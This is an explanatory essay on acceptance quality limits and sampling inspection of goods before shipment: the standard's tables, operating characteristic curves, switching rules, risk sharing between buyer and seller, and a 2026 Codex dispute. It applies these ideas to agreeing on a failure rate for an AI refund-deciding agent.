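# Acceptance quality limits in pre-shipment inspection as a precedent for agreeing AI failure rates

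## How a buyer and a seller set a defect limit and inspect goods before shipment

Pre-shipment inspection is a check of finished goods, usually at the factory, before the seller ships them. An inspector tests a random sample from the order, and the whole order passes or fails on the result. The buyer and seller agree on a defect limit beforehand and write it into the contract as an acceptance quality limit (AQL), a percentage such as 2.5%. The method suits any large order in which some units will be defective and testing every unit would cost too much.

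Companies that buy AI systems are in a similar position. An AI model makes some mistakes, its buyer cannot read every output, and somebody has to decide before release how many mistakes are too many. The developer builds and releases the model, and the deployer uses it in its own product or work. The question is whether they can agree on an acceptable failure rate the way a factory and an importer agree on an AQL, and in particular whether the method still works when the developer chooses the test cases. Answering this requires some detail about the original practice, because much of it depends on conditions that importers take for granted.

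### An order for 5,000 kettles

An importer might order 5,000 electric kettles from a factory abroad. The contract requires each kettle to boil a litre of water within a stated time, carry no current in its body and have no scratches on its finish. Each kettle is an item, and a kettle that misses a requirement has a nonconformity. Those terms come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), the second edition of the standard that inspectors know as ISO 2859-1, defines "defect" more narrowly, as a failure to meet the needs of the intended use. A kettle can have a nonconformity without a defect, or the reverse, because a contract may demand more or less than the customer needs. An inspector who works from the contract will pass a kettle that meets every clause but dribbles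 when it pours. ISO also advises against "defect" as a general term because the word has a definite meaning in law, though factories and importers still use it.

The contract then sorts defects by seriousness. ISO uses the letters A, B and C, while the trade uses names from an American military standard, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963). There a critical defect is one likely to endanger people who use or depend on the product. A major defect is likely to make the product fail or to reduce its usefulness materially, and a minor defect does neither. Each class gets its own AQL. According to QIMA, an inspection company, 2.5 is the most common figure for general consumer goods, buyers go up to 4.0 where they can live with small cosmetic faults, and critical defects typically get 0. The kettle contract follows that pattern, with a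 sample of 200 kettles:

| Class | Example | AQL | Sample passes with at most | Sample fails from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The metal body carries current | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Major | The element does not heat | 2.5 | 10 | 11 |
| Minor | A scratch on the base | 4.0 | 14 | 15 |

A kettle with a dead element and a scratch counts once, as a major defective.

The zero in the first row is a trade convention. The standard's tables start at an AQL of 0.010 percent, and no sample can establish that a lot contains no dangerous kettles. If ten of the 5,000 kettles had an electrically live body, a random sample of 200 would miss all ten about two times in three. To address this, the 1963 military standard let the purchaser's side require the supplier to inspect every unit for critical defects.

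By common practice, the inspector visits once the factory has packed at least 80 percent of the order. The kettles form a lot, the quantity that the buyer accepts or refuses as a whole. Under the 1963 rules, a lot should, as far as practicable, contain units of one type made under essentially the same conditions and at essentially the same time. ISO's 1999 definition lacks that condition, but ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), the final draft of the current edition, includes a version of it. The condition matters because a sample from mixed production runs reveals little about any one of them.

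The inspector picks cartons at random from all over the stacks and takes kettles from them without regard to their quality. If 3,000 kettles are in one hall and 2,000 in another, the inspector can divide the sample in proportion, 120 and 80, and draw at random within each hall. At the 80 percent mark, the factory still has up to 1,000 kettles to finish, and the inspector cannot select those. The result applies to them only if the factory keeps working as before.

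The inspector then fills, boils and examines each sampled kettle and counts the defectives in each class. QIMA delivers its report the same day, with photographs of the defects, a pass or fail result against the agreed AQLs and a recommendation to accept or reject. If the kettles pass, the factory ships them. Some importers pay by letter of credit, which means a bank pays the seller once the seller presents agreed documents. If those documents include an inspection certificate, a failed inspection delays payment as well as shipment.

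### Where the 200 and the 10 come from

An inspector on the factory floor looks up the sampling plan in the standard's tables and doesn't need to calculate it. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the procedure in seven steps. The parties first decide on the AQL, here 2.5 for major defects, and then on an inspection level, which determines how the sample size relates to the lot size. There are three general levels and four special ones for very small samples, and level II is the default. In the third step, they determine the lot size, here 5,000. In the fourth, the inspector looks up the code letter for that lot size at level II, which is L for lots of 3,201 to 10,000.

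The fifth step is to choose the type of plan. In single sampling, the inspector draws one sample and decides. Double and multiple plans allow a further draw when the first result falls between a clear pass and a clear failure. The sixth step is to read the limits from the table for the chosen plan. In the single sampling table, letter L gives a sample size of 200, and the limits for an AQL of 2.5 are 10 and 11. The inspector accepts the lot if the sample has ten or fewer nonconforming units and rejects it if there are eleven or more. The last step is to begin with this normal plan and follow the rules for changing or stopping inspection as results come in from later lots.

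QIMA works through the same case with 4,000 face masks and gets the same letter and the same three numbers. Its tables come from the 2008 edition of the American counterpart standard, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, but NIST notes that the basic tables are the same in the military, American and international versions. QCADVISOR's *AQL* (2023), a trade guide, also gives the sample sizes for the other levels, 80 kettles at level I and 315 at level III. It shows that the sample grows much more slowly than the lot. An order of 500,000 kettles, a hundred times larger, calls for a sample of 800 at level II, only four times as many.

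The table allows ten defective kettles in a sample of 200, which is 5 percent, twice the agreed AQL. Guides often explain this limit wrongly. ANSI's *ISO 2859-1:2026*, a blog post by the American National Standards Institute, which sells the standard, explains an AQL of 1 percent as no more than one defective item in 100, with the lot failing above that. On that reading, the kettle sample would fail at the sixth defective. The table allows more because the number of defectives varies from sample to sample. A lot with exactly 2.5 percent defective kettles holds 125 of them, and random samples of 200 from it will contain five on average, but sometimes two and sometimes eight. If the limit were five, the importer would reject such a lot nearly four times in ten by chance. The higher limit protects the seller from that risk, but leaves the buyer with the risk that a worse lot passes.

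### What the percentage refers to

The 1999 edition of the ISO standard defines the AQL as the "worst tolerable process average" when a supplier submits a continuing series of lots. The process average is the percentage of nonconforming items a factory produces while its production is stable. So the 2.5 in the contract applies to the factory's average across many orders, and any one order may be better or worse. The 2025 final draft shortens the definition to "worst tolerable quality level", but keeps the note that the concept applies only together with rules that tighten inspection, and finally stop it, when a supplier's results are poor.

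An importer who buys kettles from a factory only once is therefore working outside the definition. Importers often do this. ISO allows it, but the 1999 edition of the standard strongly advises them to look up how often the chosen plan would accept lots of various qualities, and refers them to a companion standard for isolated lots.

An AQL of 2.5 does not entitle the factory to ship 125 bad kettles. ISO says the scheme is meant to put "economic and psychological pressure" on suppliers, by refusing lots, so that their average stays at least as good as the AQL. The 1963 military standard denied the supplier any right to knowingly supply a defective unit, and the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) dropped the word "knowingly". The 1963 rules also let the purchaser reject any bad unit found during inspection, even when the lot passed.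 An importer with such a clause can refuse the ten bad kettles found in a passing sample.

### Who makes the choices

Someone has to choose the AQL and the inspection level, approve the make-up of the lot and decide what happens to a refused lot. ISO calls this party the responsible authority and deliberately leaves open who it is. In the 1999 edition, it may be the supplier's quality department, the purchaser, or an independent verification or certification body. The parties may also divide the functions in a written agreement, as they do in the kettle order. The importer and the factory set the AQLs in the contract, the factory presents the lot, and an inspection company hired by the importer draws the sample and tests it.

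The roles of buyer and seller changed between editions of the American military standard, while the tables stayed the same. In the 1963 edition, the AQL was set in the contract or by the responsible authority, which also prescribed the inspection level. In the 1989 edition, the inspection level came from the contractor's own written procedures. The Department of Defense added that "acceptable" and similar words referred only to the contractor's use of the plans and did not commit the government to accept any product. Sampling had become part of the seller's quality control, and the buyer decided separately whether to accept the goods.

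QIMA says that passing a factory's own check is not equivalent to passing an independent check at the same AQL, because the factory's staff have a reason to pass the goods. QIMA has an interest in this view because it sells independent checks, but the point is sound. ISO defines a sampling plan as a combination of sample sizes and acceptance criteria, with no rules for drawing the sample. The report would show the same sample size of 200 and acceptance number of 10 whoever chose the cartons, but those numbers have their statistical meaning only if the sample was random.

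Sometimes a regulator sets the limit instead of the buyer and seller. The FDA, the US regulator of food, drugs and medical devices, samples batches of patient examination gloves at AQL 2.5 and general inspection level II, the same settings as for major defects in the kettle order. For surgeons' gloves it uses an AQL of 1.5.

### How the standard developed

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked out the mathematics of sampling inspection at Bell Telephone Laboratories from the 1920s on, and its use became routine during the Second World War. NIST traces the military standard to three wartime sources: the US Army's tables, a set from the Navy, and research by the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. These were merged in 1950 as MIL-STD-105A. A working group from the American, British and Canadian armed services wrote the 1963 version, MIL-STD-105D, which the American National Standards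 Institute adopted in 1971 as Z1.4 and ISO adopted in 1974 as ISO 2859. EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105E (NOTICE 1), MILITARY STANDARD* (1995) reproduces the notice in which the Department of Defense cancelled its last version and referred users to the civilian standards. ISO (1989) still used the term "acceptable quality level", which the 1999 edition changed to "acceptance quality limit". The third edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), appeared in January 2026. Its main addition is a procedure for accepting some randomly chosen lots without inspection if the supplier has a good record. ISO sells the text, and the free preview ends before the definitions, so the wording above comes from the 1999 edition and the final draft. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, reports plans to revise the American Z1.4 too.

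### An AI agent that decides refunds

The standard has always covered more than physical goods. ISO's page for the 2026 edition lists records and administrative procedures among the things that users can inspect this way. The 1999 edition's examples of an item include a service and an activity, so a refund desk would qualify.

Suppose an online shop receives 100,000 refund requests a month and buys an AI agent, a program built on an AI model, to decide them. The agent reads each customer's message, looks up the order, and grants or refuses the refund. It fails when its decision breaks the shop's written refund policy, for example by refunding a coat returned after 45 days when the policy allows 30, or by refusing a customer who is entitled to a refund. The failure rate is the share of requests, drawn from a stated mix, on which the agent fails. At a rate of 2.5 percent, it would decide 2,500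 requests a month wrongly.

Parts of the method used for the kettle order also work for the shop. There is a written requirement to test against, and an inspector can count each decision as right or wrong. If a month's 100,000 decisions made up a lot, the table would give a sample size of 500 at level II.

The first difficulty in testing the agent this way is drawing the sample. The importer's inspector could open any carton because the kettles existed before they shipped. When the developer releases the agent, next month's refund requests do not yet exist, so anyone who tests it beforehand has to use other requests. If the developer picks those requests, the shop receives a count of failures but no assurance that the requests resemble what its customers will send.

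## What an agreed AQL guarantees to each side

A random sample can mislead either party by chance. The producer's risk is the probability that the buyer refuses a lot at the quality level both sides agreed to call good, and the consumer's risk is the probability that the buyer accepts a lot at the level they agreed to call bad. The AQL alone does not determine these risks, but anyone who knows the sample size and the acceptance number can calculate them.

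### The chance that a lot passes

FAO's *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling (CXG 50-2004)*, a companion to the sampling rules of the international food code, the Codex Alimentarius, gives an example in which an inspector takes 10 items from a lot that is 10 percent defective and accepts the lot if at most one of them is bad. The chance that all ten are good is 0.9^10, or 0.349. The chance that exactly one is bad is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9, or 0.387, where the factor of 10 is there because any of the ten items could be the bad one. The lot passes in either case, so its chance of passing is 0.349 + 0.387, or about 74 percent.

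The same reasoning works for any plan. For a sample of n items, an acceptance number c and a lot whose true share of defective items is p, the probability of acceptance is:

P(p) = sum for i = 0 to c of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n sampled items are defective. The binomial formula assumes that each draw is independent and has the same chance of a defect. This is slightly wrong because the inspector does not put sampled kettles back, but with 200 kettles out of 5,000 the error is less than one percentage point.

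For major defects in the kettle order (n = 200, c = 10), the formula gives these results:

| True share defective | Defective kettles in the order | Chance that the order passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | over 99.9% |
| 2.5% | 125 | 98.7% |
| 4% | 200 | 82.0% |
| 5% | 250 | 58.3% |
| 7% | 350 | 16.6% |
| 7.6% | 380 | 10.0% |
| 10% | 500 | 0.8% |

These values, plotted on a graph, form the plan's operating characteristic (OC) curve. Only an error-free check of all 5,000 kettles could ensure that every order at 2.5 percent or better passes and every worse one fails. The curve would then drop vertically at 2.5 percent. A sample gives a sloped curve instead, and a larger sample gives a steeper one. ISO printed a curve for each plan in earlier editions of its standard, but the 2026 edition replaced them with an annex on how to calculate them, so an importer who buys the current text has to do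 the arithmetic or use software.

An order can exceed its AQL and still pass inspection. With an AQL of 2.5, an order with 5 percent defects is more likely to pass than fail, and one with 7.5 percent still passes about one time in ten. The factory is much better protected. If its kettles are exactly at the AQL, only 1.3 percent of its orders fail by chance. Its risk rises a little because the inspector also applies a separate limit for minor defects. An order exactly at both AQLs fails at least one of the two tests about 3 percent of the time, if the two kinds of defect occur independently. When a buyer checks several similar characteristics, FAO suggests lowering the producer's risk in each test to keep the total risk reasonable.

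The chance that an accepted order is good depends on what the factory usually makes, so the curve does not give that either. If every order from a factory has exactly 5 percent defective kettles, the importer will refuse about four orders in ten, and the orders it accepts will be just as bad as those it refuses. Inspection improves what the importer receives only if some orders are better than others, or if the refusals push the factory to improve.

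### Why the tables favour the seller

The slant towards the seller comes from the way ISO built the tables. FAO explains that each sample size is about 1.6 times the one before (50, 80, 125, 200), and so is each AQL (1.0, 1.5, 2.5, 4.0). Moving up one sample size and down one AQL therefore barely changes the product of the two, which is the expected number of defective items in a sample from a lot exactly at the AQL. For the kettles it is 200 × 2.5 percent, or 5. It is also 5 for a sample of 125 at an AQL of 4.0 and for a sample of 500 at an AQL of 1.0, and the table gives all three plans the same acceptance number, 10.

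A seller whose goods are exactly at the AQL therefore has almost the same chance of passing under all three plans. The buyer's protection varies much more. The defect rate at which a lot still passes one time in ten is 12.1 percent with 125 items, 7.6 percent with 200 and 3.1 percent with 500. In each case it is about three times the AQL, and nobody chose that multiple. This fits the 1999 ISO edition, which describes normal inspection as a plan devised to give the producer a high probability of acceptance when the process average is better than the AQL, and does not mention the consumer's risk in that definition.

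The multiple is far larger with small samples. The next table compares plans for an AQL of 1.5 percent. The first five come from FAO's list, and the last is the standard's plan for a lot of 3,201 to 10,000 items, the range that includes the kettle order.

| Sample size | Acceptance number | Chance of refusal at 1.5% defective | Defect rate that passes one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 11% | 25.0% |
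| 13 | 0 | 18% | 16.2% |
| 20 | 1 | 4% | 18.1% |
| 32 | 1 | 8% | 11.6% |
| 50 | 2 | 4% | 10.3% |
| 200 | 7 | 1% | 5.8% |

A buyer who agrees to "AQL 1.5" and tests 13 items with none allowed to fail has a 10 percent chance of accepting a lot in which nearly one item in six is bad. By the formula, the same plan also refuses 18 percent of lots in which exactly 1.5 percent of items are bad, compared with the 5 percent that FAO gives as the producer's risk for its listed plans. Allowing no failures in so small a sample is strict mainly towards sellers of good lots.

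### Four numbers that fix a plan

The parties can avoid this by starting from the risks. FAO shows that four numbers determine a sampling plan: a good quality level, the risk of refusing a lot at that level, a bad quality level, and the risk of accepting a lot at that level. The two risks are commonly 5 percent for the seller and 10 percent for the buyer. Once the parties have agreed on these numbers, they look for the smallest sample that satisfies all four.

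FAO illustrates this with a dispute over discoloured milk powder. The customer could still use a lot if no more than 20 percent of it was discoloured, so 20 percent became the bad level. The manufacturer wanted lots with 10 percent discoloured to pass most of the time, so 10 percent became the good level. With the usual risks, that requires 109 samples, of which up to 16 may be discoloured. A good level of 5 percent would have required only 38 samples, while 15 percent would have required 500, because it takes more testing to tell the two levels apart when they are closer together.

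The kettle plan gives the seller a 5 percent risk of rejection when about 3.1 percent of the kettles are defective, and the buyer a 10 percent risk of acceptance when 7.6 percent are. The importer and the factory agreed to those levels, probably without knowing it, when they wrote "AQL 2.5, level II" into the contract. To get the same risks at 2.5 percent and 5 percent defective, they would have needed a sample of about 490 kettles and an acceptance number of 18. Every plan implies two defect rates and two risks, and the parties can negotiate what those should be.

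A seller who first tests a lot with the buyer's own plan can still have it rejected. FAO calculates that the chance of a lot passing the producer's inspection and then failing an identical one by the consumer peaks at 25 percent, when the lot has an even chance of passing each time. For the kettles, that is a defect rate of about 5.3 percent. Both sides may suspect cheating, though neither has cheated. FAO's remedies include using a stricter plan for the producer's own check or improving the goods.

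### Breyfogle's criticism and the reply

Some quality specialists think the method misleads buyers. In *Shifting the Paradigm*, a column for Quality magazine, Breyfogle (2011) considered a plan with an AQL of 0.9 percent, a sample of 150 and an acceptance number of 3. He wrote that someone unfamiliar with OC curves would probably take a pass as a sign of good quality, yet a lot has an even chance of failing only when its true defect rate reaches about 2.5 percent. A follow-up column, Breyfogle's *Example That Highlights Challenges With Acceptable Quality Level (AQL) Testing* (2011), considers a lot of 75 items with an AQL of 4 percent, for which the table prescribes a sample of 13 and allows one defective. If the inspector finds exactly one, the lot passes, but the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its defect rate is 31.6 percent, so the result does not rule out a lot in which nearly a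 third of the items are defective. Breyfogle's *Acceptable Quality Level (AQL)* (2013) goes further, saying that an AQL "statistically does not protect" the customer.

His arithmetic is right, except that he treats 13 items as a small part of a lot of 75, a simplification he acknowledges and that makes the bound somewhat too high. He also runs a consulting firm that sells a different approach. He recommends control charts, which track a process over time to separate unusual faults from ordinary variation, followed by studies of whether the process can meet the requirement. This is good advice for a factory that wants to improve, but an importer can follow it only if the factory shares its production data.

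In 1963 the Department of Defense wrote that the AQL alone "does not describe the protection to the consumer" for individual lots, and told readers to consult the OC curve. Under the standard, that protection is meant to come from the whole scheme. Breyfogle writes that the decision on a lot ignores the supplier's earlier results. That is true of a single plan, but the standard also has switching rules that take those results into account. Under the Department of Defense's 1989 version, two refusals within five consecutive lots lead to tightened inspection, with a lower acceptance number. Normal inspection resumes after five acceptances in a row. If refusals under tightened inspection reach five, acceptance under the standard stops until the supplier has corrected the problem. ISO's 2026 edition states that the standard achieves its objectives for both sides through the switching rules.

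*AQL Based Acceptance Sampling Schemes*, a guide to a statistics package, measures how much the rules add. It uses a formula that Stephens and Larson published in 1967 for the long-run share of lots that pass:

P = (a × PN + b × PT) / (a + b)

PN and PT are the chances of passing under normal and tightened inspection. The weights a and b are the average numbers of lots that a supplier spends in each state before it switches to the other. Both weights depend on PN and PT, so a poor supplier spends most of its time under tightened inspection. In the guide's example, a 200-item plan for an AQL of 1.5, tightening lowers the acceptance number from 7 to 5. Under the full scheme, the defect rate at which one lot in ten is accepted falls from 5.8 percent to 4.6 percent, and a supplier with a defect rate of 1.9 percent still has 95 percent of its lots accepted. A single plan that matched both results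 would need a sample of 359.

The effect on the kettles is larger. Tightened inspection allows 8 defectives in the sample of 200 instead of 10. By the same formula, a factory at the AQL still has 98.7 percent of its orders accepted. The share falls from 58 percent to 33 percent for a factory at 5 percent defective, and from 10 percent to 3 percent for one at 7.6 percent defective. The rule that stops acceptance altogether, which these figures leave out, makes the scheme harder still on a bad supplier.

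So the reply is sound, but the extra protection takes time to begin. A factory whose goods are 5 percent defective would present about five orders, on average, before inspection first switched to tightened, and the importer would have accepted about three of them. An importer who places two orders a year would wait about two and a half years. Many importers who write an AQL into a contract never apply the switching rules, and for them Breyfogle's criticism holds in full.

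### An order that stands alone

A single order has no later lots on which to tighten inspection, so the AQL loses the switching rules it depends on. For an isolated lot, the 1999 edition of ISO's standard defines the limiting quality, a defect rate at which the sampling plan should give only a low probability of acceptance. Limiting quality is based on what the buyer needs to avoid receiving, rather than on what the seller may deliver on average, as the AQL is. A symposium paper, *Sampling Plans with Low Consumers' Risk* (1990), observes that most sampling is concerned with the producer's risk, and recommends plans built on limiting quality for isolated lots and for defects severe enough to need extra care.

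The companion standard for isolated lots is ISO 2859-2. As Bernburg and Klauenberg (2025), in *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive*, describe it, the user looks up a lot size and a limiting quality, and the plan holds the consumer's risk at that quality to approximately 10 percent. The design also aims to keep the producer's risk to 5 percent. The plans use the exact formula for sampling without replacement, the hypergeometric distribution. If a lot of N items contains K defectives, the chance of finding y of them in a sample of n is:

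C(K, y) × C(N − K, n − y) / C(N, n)

The difference from the binomial formula matters in small lots, where each item drawn noticeably changes what is left.

Bernburg and Klauenberg also note that the risk in these plans refers to the whole lot, including the sample. This is a problem when testing destroys the sample, because the buyer receives only the remainder, though the problem is smaller for larger lots. In a lot of 90 with a limiting quality of 2 percent, the inspector tests 50 items and accepts the lot if none fails. If every possible number of defectives was equally likely beforehand, there is still a 44 percent chance that the remaining 40 items in an accepted lot miss the required quality.

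An importer with a single order for 5,000 kettles might want to reject orders that are 5 percent defective. With the same sample of 200, the acceptance number then has to fall from 10 to 5, which cuts the chance of accepting such an order from 58 percent to 6 percent. But an order that is 2.5 percent defective now fails 38 percent of the time, and the factory has to get down to about 1.3 percent to pass 95 percent of the time. If it can't, the alternative is the larger sample of about 490, which keeps the risk to both sides tolerable but requires more than twice as much testing.

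### The refund agent, tested once

An AI model that a deployer tests once before release is closer to the isolated order than to the continuing series, so limiting quality is a more suitable basis than an AQL for the release decision. ISO intends its AQL scheme for a series of lots from one producer using one production process. At release, the deployer has no earlier lots to go by, and it may never see later ones if the developer replaces the model with a new version. A deployer that checks a random sample of decisions every month after release would have a series and could then apply switching rules.

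For the shop with the refund agent, an AQL of 2.5 allows 21 failures in the sample of 500 decisions. An agent that decides 5 percent of requests wrongly, or 5,000 a month, would pass that test about one time in four. If the shop and the developer name 5 percent as the bad level and 2.5 percent as the good one, they can keep the sample of 500 and lower the limit to 18 failures. An agent with a 5 percent error rate then passes only about 9 percent of the time. The developer's risk that an agent with a 2.5 percent error rate will fail rises from just under 1 percent to about 5 percent.

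Changing the acceptance number by three failures therefore changes how the two sides share the risk, and an AQL in the contract would have set that split in the developer's favour without any discussion. Testing for rarer and more serious failures requires much larger samples. If the developer picks easy requests instead of a random sample, the shop's real risk of accepting a bad agent could be far higher than 9 percent.

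## How the two sides divide the risk and settle the number

If the sample size is fixed, the factory or the importer can reduce its own risk only by increasing the other's. A larger sample can reduce both risks, but it costs more to test. The bargain therefore depends on the cost of each kind of mistake, the cost of testing, and which side needs the deal more.

### What each side stands to lose

Suppose the importer pays $10 a kettle, or $50,000 for the order, and every kettle with a dead element that reaches a customer costs it $30 in refunds, return postage and lost business. Accepting an order with 5 percent defective kettles then costs the importer 250 × $30, or $7,500. A refusal might cost the factory $5,000 in sorting and repairs if the importer will take the order a few weeks late. If the importer cancels and nobody else will buy kettles with its brand on them, the factory could lose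 nearly the whole $50,000.

FAO recommends choosing a plan by its total cost, especially the cost of wrong acceptances and wrong refusals, and not just the cost of sampling and testing. To be fair to producers, it also asks designers of plans to consider what a producer would have to do to comply. The buyer pays for compliance through the price, because a factory that has to halve its defect rate will ask for more per kettle.

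An importer that has received ten clean orders from a factory also has less reason to pay for a large sample than one trying out a new factory. FAO describes a formal way to use prior knowledge of a supplier, called the Bayesian plan. It starts from a probability distribution for the supplier's quality, based for example on past inspections, and can need a much smaller sample.

Few importers start from a blank sheet. FAO notes that designers of plans often find it hard to decide what risk to allow, and suggests that they take a plan from the ISO tables, look at its OC curve, adjust the risks, check that they can afford the sample, and look at the curve again. The customary 2.5 for major defects and 4.0 for minor ones can serve as that starting point. An importer that wants more protection can ask for a lower AQL or for a higher inspection level, and the two have different effects on the factory:

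| Terms for major defects | Sample | Defectives allowed | Defect rate that passes 95% of the time | Defect rate that passes one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQL 2.5, level I | 80 | 5 | 3.3% | 11.3% |
| AQL 2.5, level II | 200 | 10 | 3.1% | 7.6% |
| AQL 2.5, level III | 315 | 14 | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| AQL 1.5, level II | 200 | 7 | 2.0% | 5.8% |

Moving from level II to level III gives the importer most of the protection that a lower AQL would and requires almost nothing more of the factory, but it means testing 115 more kettles. Lowering the AQL to 1.5 adds no testing, so an importer that pays for the inspection may prefer it. But the factory would have to cut its defect rate by about a third to pass as often as before, and a factory with other customers may refuse.

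Many factories never get to discuss the AQL. Large retailers commonly put their AQLs in a supplier manual, which the factory accepts along with the order. There seem to be no figures on how often buyers impose the number. But a small factory that depends on one retailer has little room to object, and a small importer buying from a large factory may have to accept the factory's usual terms.

### Agreement before trade begins

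*Proposed Draft Principles for the Use of Sampling and Testing* is the final draft of a text adopted in 2013 for Codex Alimentarius, the international food code. Under its first principle, the parties should agree before they start trading on the sampling and testing procedures and on the procedures they will follow in a dispute. They should also document and share the acceptance criteria. A later principle is that the chances of wrong acceptance and wrong refusal affect both exporters and importers, and that nobody can eliminate them entirely.

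Codex Alimentarius' working paper *Proposed Draft Principles for the Use of Sampling and Testing* (2013) lists what an agreement between the parties should contain, including the highest producer's and consumer's risks they will accept and the quality levels at which those risks apply. These four numbers determine a sampling plan. The Codex working group discussed at length how to set these levels, but in the end made them a principal point for the parties to agree on and gave no guidance on how much risk to choose.

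Hungary proposed adding to the notes that the exporter should take two matching samples before shipment, analyse one and keep the other in case of a dispute. It also proposed that the exporter's own test use a stricter limit than the legal one, with the margin based on experience and the known errors of sampling and analysis.

FAO also treats prior agreement as the ideal but concedes that direct negotiation between producers and consumers "might not always be possible". Government inspectors check much of the food trade, and they apply one rule to every exporter. That rule can still state the risks openly. FAO's example is a recommendation on packaged goods by the International Organization of Legal Metrology, which sets standards for weights and measures. If the average package in a lot holds at least the amount on the label, the chance of refusing the lot may be at most 0.5 percent. If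 the average falls short by more than a specified amount, the chance of accepting it may be at most 10 percent. Inspectors can use any plan that meets both limits.

### New Zealand's objection to the Asian plans

In March 2026, the Codex committee that reviews sampling methods met in Budapest and argued over who should bear the risk. The Codex committee for Asia had sent it sampling plans for eight regional food standards. Japan had proposed the plans, using ISO's tables, and New Zealand objected to them.

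MHLW's *第122回コーデックス連絡協議会 資料一覧* (2026), a set of papers for a domestic consultation meeting held by the Japanese health ministry, gives Japan's account. In it, Japan introduced the plans by saying that they cover product quality and have no bearing on consumers' health. Japan said that larger samples would make wrong decisions rarer but could make the food more expensive, and that most of the food is traded within Asia. It added that the Asian committee had considered both the producer's and the consumer's risk, and that the Codex sampling guidelines include the ISO plans. New Zealand objected that plans taken from the ISO standards consider only the producer's risk, and wanted experts from both committees to design new plans that balanced the two.

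Leprêtre (2026), a lawyer, puts New Zealand's case more strongly in his summary of the meeting, *Codex Alimentarius Committee on Methods of Analysis and Sampling*. He reports a concern that the plans were weak in protecting human health, although Japan had said the plans did not affect human health. He adds that delegates noted that the plans relied on a version of ISO 2859-1 that ISO had since revised.

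The delegates could not agree on the second day, so Japan submitted a summary of the Asian committee's discussions and they tried again. New Zealand still could not support the plans. China, the Philippines, Bhutan and India supported them, and the chair thought the Asian committee was unlikely to reach a different conclusion if the plans went back to it. The Budapest committee endorsed the plans, passed on the concerns, and advised the Asian committee to review the plans against the current guidelines. It also set up a working group, led by New Zealand with Germany's support, to check the sampling plans in all Codex food standards.

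New Zealand was largely right about the statistics. The ISO (1999) scheme is meant both to put pressure on suppliers and to limit the consumer's risk of accepting an occasional poor lot, but the user doesn't choose that limit, which follows from the table. Among the ISO plans that FAO lists for a good level of 6.5 percent, the one that samples 13 items and allows two defectives still has a one in ten chance of accepting a lot that is 36 percent defective. Japan's point about cost may be a good reason to accept that risk for the shape of a dumpling, but it doesn't show that anyone had weighed the 36 percent.

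After a question from Brazil, delegates at the meeting confirmed that statistics are only one part of the decision, and that each committee drawing up a sampling plan is responsible for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### What the seller does with the number

A factory that has agreed to an AQL still has to decide how much to spend on quality. Suppose it earns R for an order that passes and nothing for one that fails. If a share p of its kettles is defective, production costs C(p), which rises as p falls because fewer defects take better parts and more care. With P(p) for the chance of passing, the factory's expected profit is:

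R × P(p) − C(p)

The factory does best at the defect rate p where a slightly lower rate would cost exactly as much as it adds to the expected payment, which is where R × P′(p) = C′(p). The AQL affects this choice only through the sample size and the acceptance number, which determine P.

For the $50,000 order, with 200 kettles sampled and ten defectives allowed, cutting the defect rate from 4.0 to 3.9 percent raises the factory's expected payment by about $970. Cutting it from 2.5 to 2.4 percent adds about $150, and cutting it from 1.5 to 1.4 percent adds about $6. A factory with a defect rate well below the AQL already passes nearly every time, so the test gives it almost no reason to improve.

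The best rate also depends on how much it costs to prevent defects. Suppose one factory has to spend $2,000 divided by its defect percentage, so $1,000 at 2 percent and $2,000 at 1 percent. A second factory makes a kettle that is harder to get right, and has to spend $36,000 divided by its defect percentage. For each factory, the table shows the defect rate at which it would earn the most and the rate that minimizes the total of its prevention spending and the importer's loss of $30 per defective kettle.

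| | First factory | Second factory |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on prevention at 2.5% defective | $800 | $14,400 |
| Most profitable rate, 200 tested and 10 allowed | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Most profitable rate, 490 tested and 18 allowed | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Rate with the lowest total cost to both sides | 1.2% | 4.9% |

Neither factory aims at 2.5 percent under the ordinary plan. The second one accepts that about one order in 25 will fail, because avoiding those failures would cost more than the failures do. The larger sample pushes both factories to a lower rate, although the second factory's rate is already too low, because it spends more on preventing defects than the defects would cost the importer. If the two sides agreed to a rate of 4.9 percent, the factory would save about $4,650 on prevention and the importer would lose about $2,850 more to defects, so a discount between those sums would leave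 both better off. They cannot find that deal if they discuss only whether 2.5 percent is strict enough.

The model assumes that a refused order is worth nothing. If a refusal costs the first factory only $5,000 in repairs, its most profitable defect rate rises from 2.0 to about 2.7 percent. An importer that always accepts goods once they are repaired therefore weakens its own test, whatever AQL is in the contract.

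### Rebates, warranties and penalties

The importer can also make the factory pay for defects that turn up after the order is accepted. If the first factory owed the full $30 for each defective kettle in an accepted order, its most profitable defect rate would be about 1.2 percent, which is also the rate with the lowest combined cost for the two sides. The factory would choose roughly that rate even if nobody inspected the order.

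Inspection costs money, so an importer that trusts the factory may skip it. *Contract design and the control of quality in a conflictual environment* (Reyniers and Tapiero, 1995) models this as a game between a supplier, which chooses its effort, and a producer, which chooses whether to inspect the parts it buys from the supplier. The paper identifies contract terms under which both sides, acting in their own interest, do what they would have done in cooperation. Their companion paper, *The Delivery and Control of Quality in Supplier-Producer Contracts* (1995), models how price rebates and warranty costs affect the supplier's quality, the producer's inspections and the quality of the end product.

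A simplified game shows why the terms matter. Careful work costs the factory an extra $3,000 per order. An inspection costs the importer $600 and always catches a careless order, which the importer then refuses, costing the factory $10,000. A careless order that gets through costs the importer $12,000. If the importer always inspected, the factory would always be careful, and the importer would have no reason to inspect. If the importer never inspected, the factory would be careless. The only stable outcome is a mixture in which neither side can gain by changing its habits. The importer inspects 30 percent of orders, because 30 percent of $10,000 equals the $3,000 that carelessness saves. The factory is careless with 5 percent of orders, because 5 percent of $12,000 equals the $600 cost of an inspection.

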